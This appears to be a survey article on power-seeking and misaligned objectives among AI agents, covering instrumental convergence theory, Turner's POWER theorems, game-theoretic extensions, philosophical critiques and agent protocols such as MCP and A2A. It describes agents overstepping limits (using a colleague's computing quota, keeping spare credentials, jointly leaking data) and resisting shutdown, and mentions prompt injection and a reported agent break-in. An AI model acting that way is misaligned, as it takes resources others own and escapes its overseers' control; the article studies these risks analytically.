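# Power-Seeking and Misaligned Objectives in Multi-Agent AI Systems, and the Protocol Safeguards Proposed Against Them

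## Agents, instrumental goals and the protocols that connect agents

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser or a payment account, with little human direction at each step. Power-seeking means that an agent or a group of agents gains or keeps resources, access, influence or continued operation beyond what the people it works for authorised. Researchers disagree about how likely this is. Some argue that agents with different goals will compete for power by default. Others reply that this argument proves much less than it appears to, and still others think groups are the larger danger because they may acquire aims that no member has. The dispute took on more practical importance as companies began to connect agents that belong to different owners, and again in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.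 Some proposed remedies rely on protocols, the shared rules by which agents identify themselves, delegate work, and pay and rate one another.

### What an agent is

Most agents now in use run on a large language model, a program trained to produce text. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) define such an agent by a loop. The model plans how to make progress on the task, acts through its tools, observes the outcome, and starts again. A system without this loop is not an agent by their definition, however capable its model.

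Software called the harness runs the agent's loop by turning the model's text into actions and feeding the outcomes back as new text. Additional software, called the scaffold, supplies tools, memory and other services. If a human has to approve certain actions, the harness usually handles that check, so two agents with the same model can differ greatly in what they may do without approval.

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Principals value agents because the loop lets an agent try one strategy, see it fail and try another. This also means the principal does not specify how the agent reaches its goal. Reid and colleagues date the rapid rise in agents' abilities from late 2024 and trace much of it to a training method that rewards a model when an automatic check confirms its result. The method suits software best because a program can test another program easily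 and immediately.

Words such as "plan", "goal" and "seek" need careful reading when applied to AI agents. Reid and colleagues say an agent "plans" when it produces outputs that people would associate with planning if a human had produced them, and they imply nothing about understanding or intent. "Power-seeking" can likewise describe just a pattern of behaviour.

### One owner, a federation, or nobody in charge

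A multi-agent system contains two or more agents that can affect what the others do or know. They can do this without exchanging messages, for example by editing the same calendar or codebase. The agents can also share the same design, since one specification can run as many separate instances, each with its own context.

Control depends most on who can set rules for the whole deployment. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into tiers by the minimum governance that any two agents in them share.

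Under *singular governance*, one organisation deploys every agent. For example, an insurer that processes claims through a chain of its own agents sets each agent's permissions and can inspect or change any part of the chain. Under *federated governance*, several organisations accept a common set of rules, either by agreeing on them together or because an intermediary such as a marketplace imposes them. Each organisation controls its own agents and has to rely on those rules to govern the others. In *open environments*, also called "open agent ecosystems", agents meet over public infrastructure with no central authority. Agents that don't know each other start from distrust, and any governance comes from participants who voluntarily adopt shared standards.

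An agent's tier depends on where it operates, not on how sophisticated it is. The same purchasing agent is under singular governance while it compares prices in its owner's database, and in an open environment once its owner sends it to bargain with unknown sellers.

According to *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), members of an open network cannot assume that they share an identity provider, a policy on who may do what, an audit mechanism, a reputation system, a rule for incentives or a way to settle payments. Meanwhile, one agent's output may become another agent's instruction, evidence or grounds for paying somebody. An error that a single owner would have caught can therefore spread across several organisations before anyone can stop it.

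It is less clear how much of this already exists than the number of announcements suggests. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026 and found that organisations rarely set out to make agents coordinate. Coding tools start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel, and some customer-service systems route a query from one agent to a specialist, but often only one agent is active at a time. The Agentic AI Foundation reports more activity in *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). Its main example is Huawei, whose phone assistant Celia hands tasks to agents inside other companies' apps. Neither account establishes how common such coordination is, because the foundation promotes the A2A standard and the consultations covered only a selection of firms. The accounts are also compatible, because a phone maker and an app developer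 who know each other are closer to a federation than to an open ecosystem.

Consumers may reach the open tier sooner. Reid and colleagues point to OpenClaw and Hermes, general-purpose agents that individuals run without needing approval from a compliance department. Such agents have begun to appear as "users" of services that companies built for people.

### A borrowed quota

Suppose a researcher, Ana, tells an agent to finish a large data analysis by Friday. Her laboratory's computing cluster gives every member a weekly quota, and by Wednesday the agent has used up Ana's. It finds that the cluster will accept jobs under the account of her colleague Ben. It submits the remaining work there and finishes on time, but Ben's own jobs do not run.

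The extra computing time is an *instrumental goal*, something an agent seeks because it helps with another goal. Ben's quota was useful to the agent only for the analysis. Money, access and continued operation also help with many tasks. The thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to share such instrumental goals is called *instrumental convergence*.

The episode also counts as *power-seeking* because the agent used Ben's quota without authorisation. If Ana had asked Ben for his quota and he had agreed, the agent would have used the same machines for the same hours and nobody would have had cause to object. The cluster accepted the jobs, but a system can permit an action that nobody with the right to approve it has approved. Agents often run into such gaps because they try many routes. Power-seeking includes keeping access as well as gaining it. An agent that held on to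 Ben's account after Friday, in case the next job needed it, would be seeking power even if it never ran another job there.

*Objective misalignment* is a mismatch between what an agent or group pursues and what its principals want. Ana wanted the analysis done within the laboratory's rules, but the agent's goal was to finish it by Friday. Ana may never have mentioned the rules, training may have rewarded finished jobs regardless of method, or an outsider may have planted the goal. As Zhu and colleagues explain, a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads through the same channel. It can therefore mistake a line in a web page for an order. Security researchers call the deliberate use of this weakness prompt injection.

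Misalignment and power-seeking can occur separately. An agent that invented the results on Wednesday and stopped there would be badly misaligned but would have gained no power. An agent can also gain power without being misaligned. If Ana had told the agent to use Ben's account, it would have served its principal faithfully, and the wrong would be Ana's. Reid and colleagues leave aside failures in which a human principal breaks the agreed rules, which keeps their analysis manageable. But in an open ecosystem, even a perfectly aligned agent may serve a principal who is happy to see it take what belongs to others.

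One such episode is also weak evidence of a tendency, because a wrong default setting could have sent the jobs to Ben's account and left the same log entries. To tell the two apart, an investigator would want to know how often the agent does this when it has a choice. That frequency is the agent's *propensity*, as distinct from its ability.

### One agent, rival agents, and the group

Writers on the subject often run together three situations that call for different evidence.

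In the story as told, one agent seeks power, and the story would be the same if the cluster contained no other agents. The things to examine are that agent's training, instructions and permissions.

Suppose every member of the laboratory now has an agent with a deadline. One agent reserves more machine time than it needs, as a precaution. The others find the queue longer and reserve earlier and more. By the end of the week, half of the cluster is reserved but idle. Here *several agents compete for power*, and each is under pressure because of the others. Even an agent that would take only its share on a quiet cluster does badly if it does so on this one. Competition may also limit each agent, since none can take the whole cluster while the others are bidding for it. The result therefore depends on how evenly matched the agents are and on the rules of the queue, as well as on what each agent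 is like.

In the remaining situation, *the group as a whole gains power*. Suppose one agent may read confidential data but cannot reach the internet, while another can reach the internet but has no access to the data. By passing work to each other, they can publish the data, which no principal allowed either of them to do, even though each stays within its own permissions. Behaviour is called *emergent* when it appears in a group though nobody designed it and no member shows it alone. Reid and colleagues worry about emergent behaviour in which agent populations capture shared infrastructure or acquire collective abilities that no principal sanctioned. They add that some failures do not break down into the failures of individual agents, so an investigator who checks each agent in turn may find nothing wrong.

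The number of agents misbehaving does not show whether they are pursuing a group aim. If a hundred instances of Ana's agent all raid colleagues' accounts, they could be a group that has seized the cluster, or they could all have the same flaw, which a correction to the shared design would remove from every instance. Reid and colleagues call failures of the second kind correlated and note that a workforce of independently minded employees has nothing like them. Evidence of a group aim must first rule out a correlated failure.

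### The layers of agent protocols

A protocol is a set of rules for how programs exchange messages. The ones that matter here divide up the work roughly as follows.

- **Tool access:** the Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to outside tools, data and applications.
- **Messages between agents:** Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents find one another, delegate tasks and return results.
- **Payment:** the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) handles authorisation to pay, and x402 builds the payment into an ordinary web request.
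- **Identity and reputation:** ERC-8004, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, defines public registries of agents, of feedback about them and of checks on their work.

A single purchase can use several protocol layers. In a project by Google Cloud and PayPal, shopping agents and merchants' agents discuss products and prices over A2A, and AP2 supplies the authorisation to pay.

MCP is the most mature of the layers. Anthropic released it in November 2024 and handed it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, in December 2025. McCaffrey's *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (2026) describes the version of 28 July 2026 as the largest revision since the launch. That version tightened the rules on authorisation and guaranteed developers at least twelve months between a feature's formal retirement and its removal. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28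 to Claude* (2026) put monthly downloads of MCP's developer kits at over 400 million, four times the level at the start of the year, though downloads are a better measure of developers' interest than of how many agents are in use.

A2A began at Google in April 2025 and reached its first stable version in March 2026. That version added cryptographic signatures to the "agent card", the operator's public description of what an agent can do and how to reach it. A signature ties a card to its publisher but doesn't guarantee that the agent is as competent or honest as described. In August 2026, A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation, by which time more than 150 organisations supported A2A.

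Payment protocols are newer. Google has given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, and has published version 0.2, which covers purchases an agent makes with no human present, on instructions the user approved beforehand. A working group there, with chairs from Mastercard and Visa, is using AP2 and a contribution from Mastercard as a starting point for its own specifications, which it has yet to finish. The x402 protocol came from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The Linux Foundation (2026) opened a dedicated foundation for it on 14 July 2026 with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Google and Stripe. The protocol accepts payment types from ordinary cards to stablecoins, digital tokens that track the value of a currency.

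The registries are the least settled layer. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed its registries because A2A then assumed that the two agents already trusted each other. According to the blog post *ERC 8004 agents onchain*, the identity and reputation registries were running on Ethereum's main network by spring 2026, but the specification was still a draft and the part that records independent checks was under revision. The Agent Name Service, which moved to the Linux Foundation in November 2026, is a rival approach to identity that uses the internet's existing domain names. It establishes only who an agent is and leaves each receiving system to decide what that agent may do, according to *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation*, an article on the Linux news site It's FOSS.

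Neutral bodies now maintain most of these standards, but this doesn't mean that anyone governs the agents. A steering committee can decide what counts as a valid message, while the networks that use the standard may have nobody with the power to expel a member.

### What "protocol-level" leaves out

A protocol-level safeguard is a limit or check built into the rules by which agents connect, identify themselves, delegate, pay or rate one another. In Ana's case, it would require every job to carry a signed permission from the owner of the quota, in a form that any cluster could check, whatever model had sent the job. The term excludes changes to the model, such as developers training Ana's model until it stopped using other people's accounts. It also excludes securing the machine, as the cluster's administrators could do by finding and repairing the fault that let her agent in.

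The border is not perfectly sharp, because some machine still has to carry out the check, and designers leave much of how that is done to the machine. De Rossi and colleagues leave users to verify that the web domain in an agent's registry entry matches the agent's card. Zhu and colleagues, who favour blockchain registries, say that a shared ledger cannot be used to verify that a model's reasoning is correct or that a particular use of a tool is safe, and that an open network still needs monitoring, access control and conventional security. A check in a protocol also covers only what passes through the protocol. If Ana's agent had found Ben's password in a shared folder and logged in as Ben, it could have signed the permission itself.

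## The view that agents with different goals will compete for power by default

In the laboratory example, one agent booked extra machine time as a precaution, and the others then had to book early too. Some researchers expect similar competition almost everywhere, even among agents with unrelated goals, because nearly every goal is easier to reach with more resources, access and time in operation. This argument was first made about a single AI system, and its later extension to several agents has less support.

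### The chess robot and the convergence thesis

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. The standard example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot cannot play chess if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. It also has a reason to break into other machines and copy itself there, because more computers would help it play. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a presentation of the paper, Omohundro likens such a robot to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

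Space, time, matter and energy help with almost any goal. An agent whose goal leaves out other people's welfare has no reason to care whom it takes these resources from, even if it bears nobody any ill will. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, added computing resources to the list.

Omohundro also argues that contact with rivals pushes agents towards consistent preferences, and so towards acting as if they maximised a single measure of value. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will spend time and energy travelling in a circle, and a rival that notices can make money from it at every stage. If Omohundro is right, a crowded market would tend to produce the kind of agent that the argument about resources fits best.

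The philosopher Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the argument its usual form, which has two parts. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. This blocks the hope that a clever enough agent would automatically want what people want. The other part is instrumental convergence. Bostrom reasons that some instrumental goals are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them, and lists five:

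- staying in operation, because an agent that still exists can still work on its goal;
- keeping its final goals unchanged, because a later version with other goals would work for something else;
- reasoning better;
- having better technology;
- acquiring resources.

Later writers on power-seeking added a sixth, keeping options open, as *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes.

An agent with a limited goal may still keep seeking resources. Bostrom imagines one that has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use further resources to check the count, and then to verify that check. Each check is worth less than the last, but the agent will continue as long as checking has no downside and no other action would serve its goal better.

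Bostrom is much less sure about agents that have rivals. The most dramatic conclusions in the paper concern an agent with no serious opposition. Agents that compete with others of similar power may find that the drawbacks of acquiring more resources outweigh the benefits, and Bostrom writes that strategic considerations complicate the picture "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend". One of these considerations favours cooperation, because an agent that others don't trust will miss out on good deals. It may therefore have reason to make keeping its word one of its final goals and to let others verify that it has done so.

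Bostrom also notes that software can copy itself, so the survival of a goal may matter more to it than the survival of any one instance. Copies that share a goal would then have little reason to compete, and the prediction of competition applies to agents whose goals differ. This fits the incidents in Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, in which agents from the same company coordinated.

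*Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing groups of agents, still takes the thesis as a starting point. The thesis is weak where it infers that agents are likely to pursue power because power is useful to them. Thorstad (2026) rejects this inference in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*.

### What a lost option costs

A small calculation shows why an agent might object to a rival that isn't hostile to it. Suppose Ana's agent can run a job in any of three free time slots on the cluster. How well each slot suits the job is a random value, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If the agent takes the best slot, what will its value be on average?

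With n slots, the highest value is n/(n + 1) on average, because the n values divide the range from 0 to 1 into n + 1 gaps of equal average length, and the highest value lies one gap below 1. One slot is therefore worth 0.5 on average, two are worth 0.67 and three are worth 0.75. If another agent takes one of the three slots, Ana's agent loses an average of 1/12, or about 0.08, even if the other agent has no information about Ana's job.

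That loss is an average over everything the agent might want. Losing a slot never helps with a particular job, but it often does no harm. One time in three, the rival takes the best slot and Ana's agent falls back on one worth 0.25 less on average; the rest of the time, it loses nothing. An agent that already knows which slot it wants has reason to guard only that one.

An agent that doesn't know what its principal will ask for next week, by contrast, has reason to guard all three slots and would gain by reserving the third in advance at any price below 0.08. General-purpose agents are often in this position, so for them the average over possible goals reflects real uncertainty about future work.

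The amount at stake also depends on how many options the cluster contains. An agent loses 0.17 when its options fall from two to one, but only about 0.0001 when they fall from 100 to 99. On these assumptions, agents have good reason to compete when options are scarce and almost none when they are plentiful.

### What Turner and colleagues proved

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned this kind of reasoning into theorems. They model the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions open to the agent in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A reward function assigns every state a number and represents the agent's goal. A policy fixes what the agent does in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy collects more reward over time. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1,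 sets how much later rewards count. When γ is near 0, the agent cares about little beyond the next step, and it looks further ahead as γ approaches 1.

They then define the POWER of a state s:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy collects starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent had no control over where it started. E is the average over many reward functions, and the factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. POWER therefore measures how well an agent could do from s, on average, across many possible goals.

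The time slots are a special case. When rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2. If the agent can choose between two states and stay in the one it prefers, POWER is 2/3, and with three states it is 3/4.

The result depends on which goals go into the average. If the only goal were to be shut down, the shutdown state would have the most POWER. To avoid relying on one set of goals, Turner and colleagues take a reward function, reshuffle its values among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the reshuffled versions favour each action.

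Suppose an agent can go left, which leads to shutdown, or right, which lets it stay permanently in either of two other states. If it values each of the three end states differently, there are six ways it could rank them. Shutdown ranks first in two of these, and in the other four a far-sighted agent should go right. If going right led to a thousand end states instead of two, shutdown would rank first in only one of every 1,001 possible rankings.

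The proof generalises this count. If a reward function makes left the better choice, swapping the value of shutdown with the value of a matching state on the right makes right the better choice. Different starting functions give different swapped ones, so the functions that favour left cannot outnumber those that favour right. The theorems use "most" in this sense, and the result holds whatever the starting reward function.

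Turner and colleagues obtain two main results from this method:

- **For any discount rate**, keeping options open tends to be optimal and tends to increase POWER, provided that the possibilities one action opens up contain an exact copy of those the other opens up. Few environments are that symmetrical.
- **For an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future**, a looser condition is enough. Its optimal policies tend to end up in the larger set of states, or cycles of states, in which it can remain.

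The second result covers shutdown, since an agent that is off can't reach any other state. Turner and colleagues illustrate it with Pac-Man, keeping the game's rules but replacing its scoring with other reward functions. Under most of these, avoiding immediate death is still optimal, because "game over" is a single end state and staying alive leads to thousands of alternatives.

The theorems assume a finite number of states, an agent that can see which state it is in, and an optimal policy. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that agents in many real tasks can see only part of the situation and that learned policies are rarely optimal. They also point out that their count gives all reshuffled goals equal weight, although developers try to choose good ones, such as goals that would lead an agent to accept shutdown.

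Even inside the model, more POWER is not always better for the agent. In one constructed environment, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet the second action is optimal with probability 2/3. Reaching the larger set of options can require a detour. Tarsney (2025) argues in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that an agent's options often cannot be ranked by power at all.

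Later work relaxed the least realistic assumption, that agents act optimally. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) considers decision procedures that range from optimal to random and finds that many are "retargetable", which roughly means that changing a setting, such as the goal, redirects the procedure to different outcomes. If an agent can reach most outcomes only by staying in operation, then most settings will lead it to do so, even if it is far from optimal. This makes the argument more relevant to trained systems, but it does not establish which settings training will produce.

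The models contain only one agent, so none of this concerns competition. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. They write that they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER takes power away from others.

### Adding a second agent

In a project that Turner supervised, Stavrianos proved a result for constant-sum games, in which the players' interests are completely opposed and their rewards always add up to the same total. Chess is an example if a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, since the total is always 0. Stavrianos defines a player's POWER as the best result it could expect given how the others actually play, averaged over the goals it might have.

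If two beginners at a board game each play so badly that the other could win with perfect play, both have a POWER of 1. The total is 2, although only one of them can win. As they improve, they leave each other fewer mistakes to exploit, and the total falls. It reaches 0 at a Nash equilibrium, where each is already playing the best response to the other. Stavrianos proved more generally that in every constant-sum game, total POWER is never below the fixed sum of the rewards and equals it only at equilibrium.

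If this result carries over to less extreme cases, peaceful behaviour among less capable agents is poor evidence of how more capable ones will behave. But the theorem assumes that the agents' goals are completely opposed, so it doesn't explain why agents whose goals merely differ would come into conflict. Turner has since added a warning to the post because it treats reward functions as specifying an agent's goals, which Turner now considers a misconception about how training works. The same warning applies to the other models here.

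Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, asked what happens when agents' goals are unrelated instead of opposed. Each agent's best policy depends on what the other does, and a game can have several equilibria, so POWER for two agents has no single value. To get around this, they made the agents learn one after the other. Agent H stands for a human, and Agent A stands for an AI that learns so much faster that the human's policy seems fixed by comparison.

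1. Draw a reward function for each agent. The two can be identical, unrelated or anything in between.
2. Let H learn the best policy for its reward function while A moves at random. This represents a person in a world without advanced AI.
3. Freeze H's policy and let A learn the best policy against it.
4. Work out how much reward each agent would collect from every starting state when both follow these policies. Repeat for many pairs of reward functions and take the average.

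For the human, this gives

POWER_H(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V_H(s, γ | π_A) − R_H(s)]

where π_A is the AI's policy and V_H is what the human's old policy earns in a world where the AI follows π_A. The AI's formula is the same with the roles exchanged. (The main text subtracts the AI's reward in the human's formula, but the technical appendix has the version above. The slip makes no difference to the results, because both agents' rewards have the same average.) The situations of the two agents are not alike, however. The AI has adapted to the human, while the human is still following a policy learned before the AI arrived.

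Their smallest world is a three-by-three grid. Each of the two agents can be in any of the nine cells, which makes 81 joint states. They can share a cell, so neither can block the other. An agent has the most moves in the centre and the fewest in the corners.

When the agents have identical goals, they have identical POWER in all 81 states because they always receive the same reward at the same moment. The human is slightly better off in a corner with the AI in the centre (0.921) than with the positions reversed (0.914), because an AI that shares the human's goal makes better use of the extra moves available from the centre.

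When the goals are unrelated, the human has the most POWER when it is in the centre and the AI is in a corner. Across the joint states, the correlation between the two agents' POWER is about −0.5, so states that are good for one tend to be bad for the other. Harris and Suo call this "instrumental misalignment by default". They then gave the agents identical goals some of the time and unrelated goals the rest. The conflict disappeared once the correlation between the agents' rewards reached about 0.2, though that figure depends on how one mixes the two kinds of goals.

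This is the most direct support for the view so far, but it is weaker than the name suggests. On the small grid, the conflict is mostly one-sided. The human loses when the AI has more options, but the AI gains almost nothing by cornering the human, because the AI's POWER hardly changes with the human's position.

The agents' rewards also depend on the joint state, so one agent's position can affect the other's reward. If each agent's reward had depended only on its own cell, neither could have affected the other on this grid, and the correlation would have been zero. "Unrelated goals" here means unrelated preferences about a world the agents share. That describes two agents editing the same codebase fairly well, but is a poor description of two agents working on separate machines.

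A larger experiment gives the AI something to gain. Harris and Suo put agents with unrelated goals in a maze of 31 cells, with 961 joint states. They varied how far ahead the agents looked, and then forbade them to occupy the same cell, so that one could block the other's way. The correlations between the agents' POWER were:

| | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
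| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Blocking reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents because each loses moves when the other is right beside it, so both do better by keeping their distance. It made the conflict between far-sighted agents worse. The maze has a dead-end corridor, and the AI's POWER was highest in exactly the states where it could trap the human inside. Harris and Suo noticed that this advantage appeared rather suddenly once γ rose above about 0.9. In this case, an agent benefits from restricting another whose goal is unrelated to its own, though nobody programmed it to value the restriction.

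These results carry over only partly to an open ecosystem. Harris and Suo concede in replies to readers that their model is of little use when agents lack full information about each other. The AI trains against a fixed human policy, and the human never takes the AI into account. They also concede that the model would badly distort a game between two evenly matched chess players, because it makes the AI strictly dominant. Agents from different companies that meet in a marketplace may well be evenly matched and know little about each other. For them, the maze shows that conflict can arise from unrelated goals, but its numbers can't be used to estimate how often it will.

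### Arming for protection

One reader asked Harris and Suo about two agents that want to build exactly the same house but can't see each other's thinking. Each agent might reason that the house is safe only if that agent survives to finish it, and so gather resources to protect itself. The two could end up fighting over resources despite having the same goal. The question could not be answered with the model.

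*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) argues that it often makes sense for an individual that wants only to survive to acquire power as protection, if others might attack it and it can't rely on anyone to retaliate on its behalf. The argument does not assume optimal policies or goals drawn at random. It applies when others can harm an agent, the agent has some reason to avoid the harm, and it has nobody to protect it.

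An agent can also have a reason to protect itself without valuing survival for its own sake. Hendrycks and colleagues borrow an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an agent that has to fetch coffee can't do so if it no longer exists, so even this errand gives it a reason to protect itself. They add that the pressure should be weaker for simple goals that are easy to achieve, and stronger for ambitious goals that an agent pursues with little supervision.

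Proponents of this view cite an OpenAI hide-and-seek experiment as evidence that training can produce instrumental behaviour. The hiders were rewarded only for evading the seekers, yet they learned to build shelters out of objects lying around. This is a good example of agents taking control of resources for protection, but the rules of the game made the two sides opponents, so the experiment can't show that agents with unrelated goals would come to treat each other as threats.

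Open ecosystems come close to meeting the conditions of the security argument, since agents there start out as strangers and no central authority protects them. The argument also suggests how power-seeking might spread. An agent that fears losing access to the cluster might keep a spare set of login details. Other agents can't tell whether the spare set is for defence or attack, so they have reason to acquire their own, and that reason grows stronger as more agents do the same.

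Even an AI that fears other agents may do better by cooperating than by fighting. Shulman (2010) argues in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* that how likely an AI is to attack depends on how much it expects to gain from aggression compared with cooperation. An AI that might lose has less reason to start a conflict than one that is sure to win. Shulman was writing about conflict between AIs and humanity, but the same comparison applies between AI agents.

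The time slots can illustrate this. Suppose two agents have four slots between them. If they share equally, each has two, which are worth 0.67. If they fight, the winner gets three, worth 0.75, and the loser keeps one, worth 0.5. An agent gains 0.08 if it wins and loses 0.17 if it doesn't, so fighting benefits it on average only if its chance of winning is above two in three. Evenly matched agents should share, even if the fight itself would use up no resources.

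That assumes the other agent will keep to the deal. If there is an even chance that it will break its promise and take a slot anyway, sharing is worth only 0.58 on average, and fighting is better for any agent with more than a one-in-three chance of winning. Two evenly matched agents would then each do better to fight, even though their goals and strength have not changed.

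## The view that the argument proves too little, and what tests of single agents find

An agent may not take more than its share even if it would gain by doing so. It may care more about something else, or it may never consider the option. Some philosophers argue that the case for expecting AI to seek power is too quick to assume that an agent will do what would be useful to it. Researchers have begun to measure how often agents take power when they have the choice. The rates are mostly low, but they depend heavily on the situation.

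### From useful to pursued

Thorstad separates three claims that often go under the name of instrumental convergence:

- **Goal realisation:** some things, such as money or computing power, would help agents with many different goals.
- **Goal pursuit:** many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

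Thorstad does not dispute goal realisation, but denies that the other claims follow from it. Money would help most people with most of their goals, yet few would rob a bank even if they were sure to get away with it, because they also care about other people, fairness and the law. The argument for catastrophe depends on the strongest claim, so its proponents have to show that agents will have no such scruples.

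The usual informal defence of the argument is that developers will deploy misaligned agents and that misaligned agents will seek power without limit. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. An agent that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To be dangerous, an agent would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or value something else so much that enough of it would outweigh any harm to people.

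Training sometimes produces strange goals. One agent, rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head so that it could not see them. Another was trained to open chests with keys but collected keys instead. Thorstad objects that these were very simple systems, whereas a language model understands what people mean. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and explained why. The answer is weak evidence of how the model would act, because an agent can explain a rule correctly and then break it. In one of the experiments below, most of the agents that broke a rule had first opened the document containing it.

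Thorstad also has three objections to the theorem of Turner and colleagues, which counts how many reshuffled goals favour keeping options open:

- **It is about the wrong thing.** The theorem concerns agents that avoid shutdown. This would make an agent that wanted to disempower people harder to stop, but it gives no reason to expect that an agent would want to.
- **A trick defeats the count.** Suppose designers replace the single "off" state with a huge network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, in which it counts sheep. The theorem now implies that most goals favour going there. If its defenders accept this, the danger has an easy remedy. If they answer that a sensible agent would see little difference between counting sheep and being off, they can no longer rely on counting states.
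- **Reshuffled goals may not be likely goals.** There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the street, so most reshufflings of a kind person's values favour harming her. It doesn't follow that the kind person only narrowly escaped being a criminal.

The last objection depends on how reliably training instils good values. The theorem doesn't model training, so it can't settle this, but Thorstad's confidence that capable systems will learn better values also needs evidence.

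The catastrophes Thorstad discusses are also much larger than most of what could go wrong in a marketplace of agents. An agent that takes Ben's computing quota is only pursuing something useful further than it should. If many agents did the same, their owners could suffer serious losses even if no agent would ever come close to causing a catastrophe.

### Why power does not always predict a choice

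In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney tries to find which part of the thesis holds without any knowledge of an agent's goals. In the model, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome. It always picks the option with the highest expected value, but the values it gives to outcomes are random, and no outcome is favored in advance. Its power is the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about.

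Tarsney proves that if one option lets an agent bring about everything that a second option does, and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first option widens the range of outcomes in every direction, as extra money might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept some risk to get it. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because an agent that keeps running can usually do nothing, which has the same result as being shut down.

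Most real options involve a trade-off, and then the ranking can fail. Suppose chance decides which of four queues a job from Ana's agent will join, and the agent can use one of two tools:

- **A veto** rules out one queue and leaves each of the others with a chance of 1/3.
- **A boost** gives one queue a chance of 1/2 and leaves each of the others with 1/6.

If three queues are good and one is terrible, the agent should use the veto, which guarantees a good result, because the boost would leave a 1/6 chance of the terrible queue. If only one queue is good, the agent should use the boost, which gives it a 1/2 chance of getting that queue, compared with 1/3 under the veto. So neither tool gives more power in a sense that would predict which one an agent with unknown goals would choose. Tarsney uses choices like this to prove that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what such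 an agent would choose.

The exception is an agent that can get absolute power, or close to it. An agent that can bring about any outcome at will faces no trade-off, so that position suits almost any goal. But Tarsney thinks that convergence may be relatively uninformative about what agents will do when many of them are powerful, none can hope to dominate, and seeking power is risky and closes off other opportunities. An open agent ecosystem is much more like this second case, so the general argument is least informative about the agents that are supposed to compete with one another.

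One agent's power also doesn't always come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all accept any topping one of them suggested, so each has complete power over the order. Agents become rivals for power when they want different things and won't give way. Tarsney leaves the question of when agents will tend to disempower others to later work.

### Carlsmith's conditions for power-seeking

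The philosopher Carlsmith, whose version of the argument Thorstad analyses, has conceded part of the criticism. In an essay that was online by September 2025, before Thorstad's 2026 text, Carlsmith writes that people often leave instrumental convergence too vague, and includes some of Carlsmith's own earlier work in this. The essay replaces the general thesis with three sets of conditions:

- **Agency:** the agent makes plans, the plans drive its behaviour, it carries them through, and it considers plans that involve seizing power.
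- **Motivation:** the agent cares about results in the world, over a long enough period to gain the power and use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish some code may have no time to break into other computers.
- **Incentives:** all things considered, seeking power is the agent's best option by its own standards.

Carlsmith expects agents to meet roughly the first two sets of conditions by default, because companies want assistants that can plan and carry out long tasks. Incentives are less certain. They depend on how much the agent wants the power, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, how likely success is, how bad failure would be, and how good its best legitimate alternative is.

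A simple inequality can represent this. Let p be the chance of success, S the value of success to the agent after subtracting its dislike of the methods, F the value of failure, and L the value of its best legitimate option. Seeking power is then the better choice if

p × S + (1 − p) × F > L

Suppose S is 0.9 and F is 0. If the legitimate option is worth 0.6, the agent should seek power only if its chance of success is above 2/3. If something blocks the legitimate option and lowers its value to 0.1, a chance above 1/9 is enough, even though the agent's goals have not changed.

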